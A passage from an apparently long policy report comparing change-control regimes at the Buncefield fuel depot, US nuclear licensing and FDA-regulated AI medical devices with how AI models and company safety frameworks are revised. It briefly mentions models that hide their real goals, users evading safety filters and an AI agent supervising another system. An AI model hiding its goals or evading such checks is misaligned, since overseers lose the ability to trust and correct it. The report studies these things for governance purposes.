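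| 1996 | 190 metres | A tank fails suddenly and burning fuel spreads beyond the wall |
| 2001 | 185 metres | The same, with slightly different inputs |

The distance was still 185 metres after another application in July 2005, five months before the explosion. HSE had improved its method over the years, and in 1996 it began assuming a more severe fire. But every calculation started from a pool fire, so the reviews made the result more precise without testing whether a pool fire was the right accident to assume.

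The same assumption affected the emergency arrangements, which treated a fire in a single tank as the worst case. HOSL's risk assessments left out fires in several tanks at once, although the company knew they were possible. The pumphouse that supplied the whole depot with firefighting water stood downhill from Tank 912, right beside the wall around the tank. The vapour flowed straight to the pumphouse, whose location might have been tolerable if the only danger had been a contained fire.

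The explosion was also unexpectedly strong. A standard method predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks beside the depot, roughly enough to crack ceilings and break windows. The Board's best estimate of the actual pressures was 700 to 1,000 millibars, which can destroy any unreinforced building. For planning purposes, HSE assumes that 600 millibars would kill half the people in an occupied building.

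Burning vapour normally produces high pressures only when something confines it or when obstacles, such as a tangle of pipes, make the flame speed up. The car parks seemed to have little confinement and few obstacles. In July 2006 the Board still could not explain what had happened and called for more research. Its final report, in December 2008, included new information on the mechanism, according to the law firm CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.

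So there were two errors, and correcting only one might not have changed much. Even if a reviewer had insisted on adding an overfilled tank to the list of accidents, the standard method would have predicted a fairly weak blast, and HSE could reasonably have kept the pool fire as its worst case.

### What changed afterwards

In February 2006, before the explosion had been fully explained, the authority sent a safety alert to about 1,100 operators. Inspectors then visited all 108 large fuel depots in Great Britain. When investigators identified the problem with the test lever, HSE warned other sites that used the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping.

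The planning assumptions took longer to revise. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007) began by recommending that depots plan for vapour cloud explosions and severe fires in several tanks, neither of which people had considered realistic before. The Board also pressed HSE to review its planning advice, and suggested giving more weight to how likely accidents were and how many people lived or worked nearby. A joint group of regulators, companies and unions wrote new standards for fuel depots, covering all 25 of the Board's recommendations on design and operation.

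The Board also proposed that the industry collect data on overfilled tanks, spills and faulty alarms and share the lessons between sites, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*.

The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025), a post marking the explosion's twentieth anniversary, credits this work with making sites safer. It notes that no accident at a COMAH site had caused serious off-site environmental harm in the previous 13 years. That is encouraging, but such accidents were already rare, and the record can't show whether reviewers would now notice another hazard that everyone had ruled out.

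### A known hazard and a new one

Vapour cloud explosions were already known in 2005. One had destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, in the north of England, in 1974 and killed 28 workers. That accident shaped Britain's rules on major hazards and, through them, the first Seveso Directive.

There were closer precedents than Flixborough, which was not a fuel depot. Within seven months of Buncefield, the Board had listed seven similar petrol accidents that happened between 1962 and 1999. Four involved an overfilled storage tank: Newark, New Jersey, in 1983; Naples in 1985; Jacksonville, Florida, in 1993; and Laem Chabang, Thailand, in 1999. The Board warned that some of the seven might not help explain the force of the Buncefield explosion, because those sites may have had more obstacles to speed up the flame. But the accidents did show that an overfilled petrol tank could produce a cloud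 that exploded.

The main mistake at Buncefield was therefore to wrongly exclude a known hazard. A reviewer can catch that kind of mistake without predicting anything, by comparing the plan with past accidents and asking why one is missing. The operator then has to give a reason that others can check. At Buncefield that reason would have been weak, at least if it was that a tank could not produce such a cloud.

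That check does not help with a wholly new hazard. A reviewer of an AI model who did not think of the right test could miss capabilities such as those behind the hacking by AI agents in 2026. Petrol had behaved the same way since the depot opened in 1968, so reviewers had 37 years to notice the mistake, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within a few months.

The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it should not reassure AI developers. Operators and regulators missed a hazard that was comparatively easy to find, even though they had decades to look for it and several accidents to learn from. Reviewing the plan more often would not have been enough, because HSE had already recalculated the planning distance twice and assumed a pool fire both times. It would have been more useful for someone who did not share that assumption to examine the accidents the plan had left out.

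## Nuclear licensing: slow first approval, faster handling of changes

HOSL ran its depot at Buncefield while the authority was still assessing its safety report. In the United States, a nuclear operator cannot run a reactor until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has accepted the reactor's safety analysis, which usually takes years. Once the plant has its licence, the operator can make many changes without asking, as long as the changes stay within what the NRC has already accepted.

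Both stages depend on the plant's final safety analysis report, the nuclear industry's version of a safety plan. It describes the plant, the limits it must operate within, and the accidents the operator has analysed, such as a burst coolant pipe or the loss of outside power.

### How long the first approval takes

| Project | What the NRC reviewed | Application | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
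| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Licence to build and run two large reactors | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3 years 11 months |
| NuScale | Design of a small modular reactor, without a site | December 2016 | January 2023 | 6 years |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor | March 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |

The three reviews covered different things. Vogtle's licence relied on a standard reactor design that the NRC examined separately, and on a site permit that the company had applied for in 2006. NuScale's six years include more than two that the NRC spent turning its approval into a formal regulation, after its staff finished the technical review in August 2020. Kemmerer's permit covers only construction, so its developer, TerraPower, still needs an operating licence.

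A second review of a similar design can go faster. The NRC accepted a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor for review in July 2023 and approved it 22 months later, in May 2025. This approval did not require a new regulation, and the reviewers already knew much of the design.

NRC staff began the formal review of the Kemmerer plant in May 2024 and published a safety evaluation in December 2025 (NRC, 2026). The technical review took nine months less than the NRC first estimated, according to Power Magazine. The whole process finished five months ahead of the original schedule, but three months after a tighter target the NRC set in 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*). TerraPower does not expect to complete the plant until 2030.

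### Which changes need approval

A nuclear plant may run for 60 years, and over that time its operator will replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new electronics. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which of these changes need the NRC's approval first. The current text is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

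An operator first checks whether a proposed change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and conditions written into the licence. If so, the operator needs a licence amendment. Otherwise, it checks the change against eight criteria and needs an amendment if the change meets any of them.

| | The operator needs approval if the change would… | Example |
|---|---|---|
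| 1 | make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | A new valve that sticks open more often |
| 2 | make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | Extra load on a backup generator |
| 3 | make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse | Filters that let more radioactive gas through |
| 4 | make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | A new drain that carries leaks outside the building |
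| 5 | create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report | One computer that can disrupt two systems at once |
| 6 | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report | A valve that now fails open instead of closed |
| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Higher permitted pressure in the containment building |
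| 8 | depart from the report's methods of analysis | A new computer model of how the fuel heats up |

The first four criteria allow small increases. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed normally treats a rise of up to 10 per cent in an accident's frequency as minimal. The fifth criterion does not, so a change that introduces a new kind of accident needs approval even if it makes every known accident rarer.

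The allowance for small increases dates from a rule by the NRC (1999). The older test, which the Federal Register (1998) quotes, required approval whenever the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", even slightly. Operators had applied that test inconsistently. The NRC kept the part of it that covered accidents "of a different type".

### One change that passes and one that fails

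Suppose an operator wants to replace a worn emergency cooling pump. The new pump takes 12 seconds to reach full flow, two seconds longer than the old one, but the safety analysis assumes 15 seconds, so the calculated consequences of an accident stay the same. The new pump fails no more often than the old one, and if it does fail, a second pump takes over, as the report already describes. The new pump cannot start an accident, it does not affect any barrier limit, and the operator has not changed its method of analysis. If the technical specifications also stay the same, the operator can install the pump without asking the NRC. The operator must record why the change passed and keep that record for as long as it holds the licence.

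The operator might also want to replace two old controllers with one computer. One controls the water supply to the steam generators, and the other runs the valves that release steam. The computer is more reliable than either controller, so each system should fail less often. But a single software fault could now cut off the water and open the steam valves at the same time. The safety analysis report covers each failure separately but not both together, and the combination would need its own analysis. The change therefore fails criterion 5, and the operator has to apply for an amendment and wait for approval.

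The rule works only if someone at the plant thinks of that combined fault. Industry guidance also limits criterion 5 to accidents about as likely as those already in the report. This spares operators from analysing every very unlikely event, but it brings back the kind of judgement that failed at Buncefield.

Criterion 8 can block changes that would improve the analysis. In comments on guidance for the rule, published by the NRC, one commenter suggested that a change would pass easily if the operator ran the same method on a workstation instead of a mainframe and the results differed by less than 1 per cent. Switching to a better method is harder, because the operator needs an amendment unless the new results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the method for that purpose.

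### What the NRC hears afterwards

The operator must send the NRC a brief description of the changes it made under 50.59, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires it to update the safety analysis report every year or within six months of each refuelling shutdown, with no more than 24 months between updates. An update may omit changes made in the six months before it is filed, so a change made at the start of that period can be missing from the NRC's copy for up to 30 months.

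This is looser than the Seveso III Directive, which requires operators to give advance notice of significant modifications, whereas the NRC may not learn of the new pump until two years later. But American operators must justify each decision in writing against the eight criteria, so an inspector can check the reasoning long afterwards.

The rule only partly addresses the way minor changes add up. When the operator evaluates a change, it must treat the safety analysis report as including all changes made since the last update. This helps it notice when two changes interact, but it also means that the operator compares each new change with a slightly less safe plant. A series of minimal increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one without ever needing approval, the kind of drift that the French review notice for chemical sites is meant to catch.

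### The ten-year review

Section 50.59 applies only when the operator changes something. It does not require anyone to check whether an unchanged plant is still safe enough after, for instance, geologists find a fault nearby. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years for this purpose.

Its guidance divides the review into 14 areas, including the plant's design, the condition and ageing of its equipment, accident analysis, hazards such as floods and earthquakes, experience at other plants, staffing and safety culture, and emergency planning. The operator compares each with current standards, not only those in force when the plant was built. It then considers the findings together, since several tolerable weaknesses might combine into a serious one, and proposes improvements.

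EU law requires such a reassessment at least every ten years. Britain, Canada and South Korea also use periodic reviews. After each review in France, the regulator sets the conditions for the reactor's next ten years of operation. These reviews can catch gradual drift and outdated assumptions, but ten years is a long time to wait to find them.

The United States does not require these reviews. The NRC holds that continuous inspection and its power to impose new requirements on existing plants achieve the same result. American plants undergo a large review when they renew their licences, but it focuses on ageing. Renewals now last 20 years, and the NRC has proposed extending them to 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That change would make the renewal review much less frequent.

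### The 18-month limit

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, set a limit of 18 months for decisions on building and operating new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running, Power Magazine reported. The decision on Kemmerer, which applied before the order, came 22 months after its formal review began. The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations.

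In March 2026 the NRC still expected to meet the executive order's deadline for rewriting its rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it had proposed nearly all the new rules but finished few of them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, then told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year", Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The deadline has now passed with the rewrite incomplete.

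The rules that the NRC has finished mostly affect how it handles applications:

- A rule on the hearings that the NRC must hold even when nobody objects took effect in May. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) makes them more flexible.
- Applicants may use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have already tried out. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reproduces the NRC's announcement of 22 October, describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.
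- Hearings on disputed applications will start while the staff are still reviewing them. Most should take about a year and the simplest six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- The NRC's independent committee of safety experts will concentrate on new designs and significant safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the announcement of 12 November.

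The changes to 50.59 were still a proposal in late October. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, unveiled in July, would loosen the section. Operators could use calculated risk figures, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, to show that a change meets neither criterion 1 nor criterion 2. They would need a risk model that covers the change and that the NRC has already accepted, and they would have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. The criterion on accidents of a different type would not change.

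The second proposal concerns criterion 8. The NRC would approve an operator's programme for testing new methods of analysis, including how it measures their uncertainty, instead of approving each method in turn. The operator could then adopt a new method without an amendment. The NRC argues that computing has improved so much since 1999 that the current rule discourages operators from using better tools.

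Other plans would reduce what operators report to the regulator or let them do more on their own. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists proposals from September that include less routine reporting and new requirements for reporting events that are not emergencies. In November the NRC published draft guidance intended to encourage digital upgrades, including upgrades to the systems that shut down a reactor, according to *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). The combined controller in the example above shows why such upgrades need care.

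### Does speed cost safety?

Nieh says it does not. He told Reuters that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if a decision needed it, and would not approve anything unsafe. The NRC also expects the July proposal to save it and the industry $1.86 billion, before discounting. It argues that the old rules contain "unnecessary conservatism" and that reviewers waste time on remote risks and duplicated work when they could be working on more important problems.

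The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, objected in September that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the White House must now approve changes to the agency's regulations. Nieh rejected this, saying the NRC still makes its own decisions. The criticism is mainly about whether reviewers could miss a deadline without political trouble, since exceptions to a time limit protect safety only if the regulator feels free to use them.

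The effect of faster licensing on safety review depends on where the NRC saves time. Holding a hearing during the technical review, instead of after it, saves months without reducing what the NRC examines. Reusing test data can also be harmless, because applicants must still identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

Narrowing the expert committee's work carries more risk. Its members will still review first-of-a-kind designs and emerging problems, but they will have fewer chances to question familiar designs. Familiar kinds of site can also have serious accidents, as Buncefield did. Kemmerer cannot settle the argument either way, because a permit for an unbuilt plant is not evidence of how safely it will run.

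### What an AI model would be compared with

At the median gap of 77 days between models, about seven new models would be released during an 18-month review. A regulator could not spend that long on every release, but it might assess one model thoroughly and apply a change test to its successors, as the NRC does with reactors. US medical device regulators go further and let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance.

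But all eight criteria refer to the safety analysis report. For six of them, the operator compares a change with accidents or malfunctions it has already evaluated, and for the other two, with limits or methods that the report describes. An operator without such a report could not apply any of the criteria.

A test for changes also has to suit the safety case it is applied to. The NRC found that the criteria in 50.59 "may not readily apply" to some new reactors whose safety case relies more heavily on calculated probabilities. A Federal Register (2026) notice from June therefore offers those plants a different test, which they need an exemption to use. If a test written for conventional reactors does not fit all new ones, it won't fit an AI model without major revision.

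A reactor's designers can make a fairly complete list of possible accidents because the plant has a fixed purpose and well-understood physics. They can work through what would happen if the core produced too much heat, if it lost its cooling or if a barrier broke. The possible harms from a general-purpose AI model are not limited in the same way, because they depend on what people ask of it and which other systems it can reach, as well as on what it learned in training.

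A regulator could use at least three baselines, each of which would catch different changes: a list of harms the developer has analysed, the test results of the last fully assessed model, or a description of the tools and data the model may use.

| Change | List of harms | Last model's test results | Permitted tools and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tone becomes calmer | No difference | No difference | No difference |
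| A new model finds software flaws more easily | Already on the list, but now more likely | Higher scores | No difference |
| The same model can now make payments | Fraud may be a new entry | No difference | New access |
| A new model has a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for | No entry | No score | No difference |

A regulator would need all three, since otherwise a developer could choose the one that shows no difference. Someone other than the developer would also have to approve them. A list with vague entries such as "misuse" would make almost any new harm look like one the developer had already analysed, rather than an accident of a different type.

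This could work well for small updates. If the underlying model, its safeguards and its access all stay the same, a developer can reasonably show that an update that makes the model's tone calmer creates no new kind of accident. A newly trained model is much harder to clear. Its abilities may have changed in ways that no list or test covers, so the developer often wouldn't know the answer to criterion 5.

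A cautious regulator would treat that answer as a failure and require approval, so most new models would join the slow queue that the change test was supposed to avoid. A more lenient regulator would let the model through if known tests found nothing, and would overlook the last row of the table. US government testing of AI models takes weeks, not years, which would shorten the queue but would not supply the missing list of accidents.

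## Medical devices that use AI: approving future changes in advance

The NRC's change test applies once an operator has a particular change in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a change to a medical device earlier, before the manufacturer has made the change or even collected the data it will need.

By June 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices after they go on sale. Many of these devices analyse medical images. Their manufacturers could retrain them whenever hospitals supply new images, but FDA's rules normally require a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers usually retrain a model to change its performance, so retraining often falls under this rule.

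Most manufacturers therefore lock the model, which means leaving it as it was when FDA authorised it. A locked model may still make more mistakes than it did in testing if a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating older patients. FDA's database of adverse events is unlikely to reveal this, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

### Section 515C

FDA suggested approving future changes in advance in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave this approach a specific legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may later make any change consistent with the plan without a new submission.

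FDA still approves the changes, but it approves a whole set at once, and the manufacturer can then release each update as soon as it passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer records the update in its own files and tells users what has changed. FDA may not see the details until the manufacturer's next submission, although it can require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

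The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it.

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised, called the predicate. Section 515C also requires the predicate to be the version that FDA cleared, without any changes made later under a plan. This guards against the gradual drift that is possible at nuclear plants.

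Plans are optional, and section 515C sets no review interval for them.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA issued its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025. It has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details and hypothetical devices below. The guidance is not binding, but the statute and FDA's device regulations are.

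| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Example for a tool that reads chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen | Retrain once a year to find more misplaced feeding tubes |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update | Test on X-rays the model has never seen, with limits fixed in advance |
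| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests control the risks | A more sensitive tool may raise more false alarms and delay other patients |

The FDA recommends that manufacturers propose only a few changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, whereas "raise sensitivity by retraining on images from the same kinds of machine" could be acceptable. The manufacturer should also say whether software will apply the updates automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.

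The protocol deals with two problems that came up at chemical sites, outdated evidence and gradual drift. FDA wants to know how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients and medical practice. It also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses in performance do not add up unnoticed.

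If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer cannot simply relax the limits after a poor result. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Act, and FDA can ask a court to have it seized.

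### Which updates can ship

One of FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that radiologists can read the urgent images first. FDA gives no figures for this device, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose the authorised version finds 88 per cent of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 per cent of well-placed ones (its specificity). The plan allows retraining on new X-rays. The manufacturer must test each new version on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with well-placed ones. It may release the version only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 88 per cent for both measures.

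| Update | Sensitivity (interval) | Specificity (interval) | Can it ship under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Retrained as planned | 92% (89–94) | 90% (89–91) | Yes |
| B. Retrained as planned, with a weaker result | 90% (87–92) | 90% (89–91) | No, sensitivity misses the limit |
| C. Same scores as A, but experts labelled the test images by a different method | 92% (89–94) | 90% (89–91) | No, the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
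| D. Same as A, but the tool also detects collapsed lungs | 92% (89–94) | 90% (89–91) | No, the plan does not include this function |

Update B found 450 of the 500 misplaced tubes, or 90 per cent, about ten more than the original version would be expected to find. With only 500 cases, this apparent improvement could be luck. Because the manufacturer fixed the limit beforehand, it cannot decide afterwards that 90 per cent is good enough.

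Update C would probably need a new submission even though its scores are as good as Update A's. A different labelling method changes what counts as a correct answer, so the scores no longer measure the same thing.

Update D is based on an FDA example in which the tool detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. The update still needs a new submission, because FDA has never considered what happens when the tool misses a collapsed lung, or how to test for that. The manufacturer could presumably release the better tube detection in the meantime, without the new function.

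### A real update

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. Version 2 adds a second model, which has a newer design and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

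| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Minimum | Largest acceptable loss against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | Above 30% | Less than 10 points |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | Above 80% | Less than 10 points |

Version 2 passed. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and raised 26 false alarms, while version 1 identified 34 and raised 29. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 not be much worse than version 1.

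The limits were rather loose. Ten points is about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity, so a somewhat less sensitive version could have passed if the test had ruled out a ten-point loss. Staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, also co-authored the study. Still, the limits and the results are public, so outsiders can judge whether the limits were strict enough.

Under its plan, IMVARIA added a new type of model and new kinds of data, but the tool still helps doctors diagnose the same disease. FDA is fairly flexible about how a device works as long as its purpose stays the same.

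### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the option, although counts differ. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent.

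A third study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 radiology AI devices cleared with plans in 2025. With the 28 from 2024, that makes 50 in two years, more than Dabek's total for three. Poor records may explain some of the difference. For nine of the 34 devices in the third study, the researchers had to resolve discrepancies between FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices. The study also reports a total of 170 devices with plans up to April 2026, but this seems to include devices without AI.

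The public descriptions of these plans are often incomplete. Dabek's team looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment, and found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. The radiology study gave the descriptions an average score of five out of eight. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much a device's performance would have to drift before the manufacturer retrained it. FDA sees the full plans, which may include these details, but a hospital choosing between devices cannot check.

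Dabek's team could not say why so few manufacturers use plans. One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to know when it first applies what it will want to change later. Another is FDA's caution. In November 2024 an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any device that keeps adapting during use, Healthcare Dive reported. The published counts cover plans rather than the updates made under them, so it is unclear how much retraining the system has sped up.

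### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. A "substantial modification" to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. But if the system continues to learn after going on sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

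*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. If "accuracy may change as the system learns" were enough, the exemption could cover almost any retraining. In its guidance, by contrast, FDA asks the manufacturer to link each change to a particular test.

Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for significant changes, so an update could be exempt under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under this regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the proposal but note that it would cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating changes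 to innovative devices is often impossible. They also report that the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so there is little experience to show how strictly authorities will interpret the exemption.

### Which AI updates could be approved in advance

Frontier developers could describe many of their changes beforehand, such as an update that only makes a model's answers shorter or calmer. The developer could agree in advance to rerun its tests for dangerous abilities and to release the update only if the scores stayed close to those of the last fully assessed model.

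Approval in advance may suit safeguards even better. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has a fixed purpose and makes errors that people can count, much like a medical test. A regulator could approve a plan under which each new filter must block at least 99 per cent of 2,000 dangerous requests that the developer has never seen, and refuse no more than 1 per cent of ordinary biology questions. The developer could then retrain the filter every week, whereas waiting for consent to each change could leave a known weakness open for months.

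Unlike a feeding tube, though, a filter has to work against people trying to evade it. It could keep passing the same test while users shared a new way around it online. The protocol would therefore need to require new attacks for each test, preferably devised by people outside the company.

New general capabilities are much harder to approve in advance. The closest case in FDA's guidance is a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it as planned and finds that it can now also predict instability, which nobody had intended. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability.

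Approving a plan for future changes in advance works for a patient monitor because the manufacturer decides what appears on the screen. Even if the software can predict that a patient will become unstable, that ability has little effect if the monitor never displays the prediction. Users of a general-purpose AI model can often use an ability just by asking, even if the developer doesn't advertise it or know about it. The model also has no narrow intended use that a regulator could rely on to judge which abilities are outside the plan.

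A regulator could instead approve a ceiling on scores in tests of dangerous abilities. Any new model that stayed below the ceiling could go ahead, however the developer had trained it. This would suit small or specialised models. But developers usually build their leading models to be more capable than the previous ones, so those models could soon exceed the ceiling and need a full review. The ceiling also wouldn't protect against dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test.

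FDA now faces a milder form of this problem with devices that use generative AI, such as software that writes free text about a patient. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how it should assess these devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards. FDA suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmark tests after modifying a device, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). FDA also asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another AI system. A manufacturer that updated the supervising agent would be changing one of its own safety checks, so the plan would need a separate test for that agent.

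## Company safety frameworks: how often they were rewritten and why

An AI company can rewrite its frontier safety framework on its own authority. California now requires large developers to publish such changes, but only after they make them. By contrast, a medical device manufacturer that wants to relax the limits in its change plan after a disappointing test needs FDA to authorise the new plan.

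Since 2023 Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI two of its Preparedness Framework.

A company may have good reasons to rewrite its safety framework. A model may reach a capability threshold before the company has defined the matching safeguards, or models may do so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. But a company can also use a rewrite to loosen a commitment, and a single revision may have several of these reasons behind it.

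### Anthropic's nine versions

The dates, changes and reasons below come mostly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, a graded set of safeguards in which ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Major release nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | – | Claude 2, two months earlier |
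| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Drops fixed tests in favour of a general case that a model is far from each threshold; full assessments every six months instead of three | Fixed tests may miss new risks, and frequent testing left no time to improve the tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one week later |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, splits the AI research threshold in two and drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier |
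| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | The threats in question depend little on theft by insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; adds regular Risk Reports | If one company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
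| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews | None in the log | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely | Claude Fable 5, two weeks later |
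| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets a Risk Report describe the position up to 30 days before publication | The threshold was hard to apply, and thorough reports take time | Claude Fable 5, four weeks earlier |

Anthropic's eight policy revisions came 128 days apart on average, but the last four came within 134 days. For a while, the company revised its policy about twice as often as new models appeared, though most of those changes were small.

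In its 2024 revision, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its policy updates page acknowledges that it had finished one earlier round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). A three-day delay hardly matters, and hurried tests can miss abilities that careful ones would find. But Anthropic could extend its own deadline, whereas a chemical operator that submitted its safety report late could not give itself ten years for the next one.

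Version 3.0 loosened the policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models but no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its main competitors can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

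Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would carry on and it would lose influence over safety. The argument has some force, but a commitment to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and in that situation the new policy leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported such a decision on 30 November.

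### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

| Framework | Main change | Stated reason | Major release nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Beta, 18 December 2023 | First version | – | GPT-4 Turbo, six weeks earlier |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion; allows riskier releases under some conditions | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most | o3 and o4-mini, the next day |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, 17 May 2024 | First version | – | Gemini 1.5 Flash, three days earlier |
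| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Adds measures against models that hide their real goals | Work with outside experts and experience with Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), the next day |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation | To stay ahead of emerging risks | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Adds new capability levels and stricter security against misuse | To follow new and emerging risks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in METR's log two days earlier |

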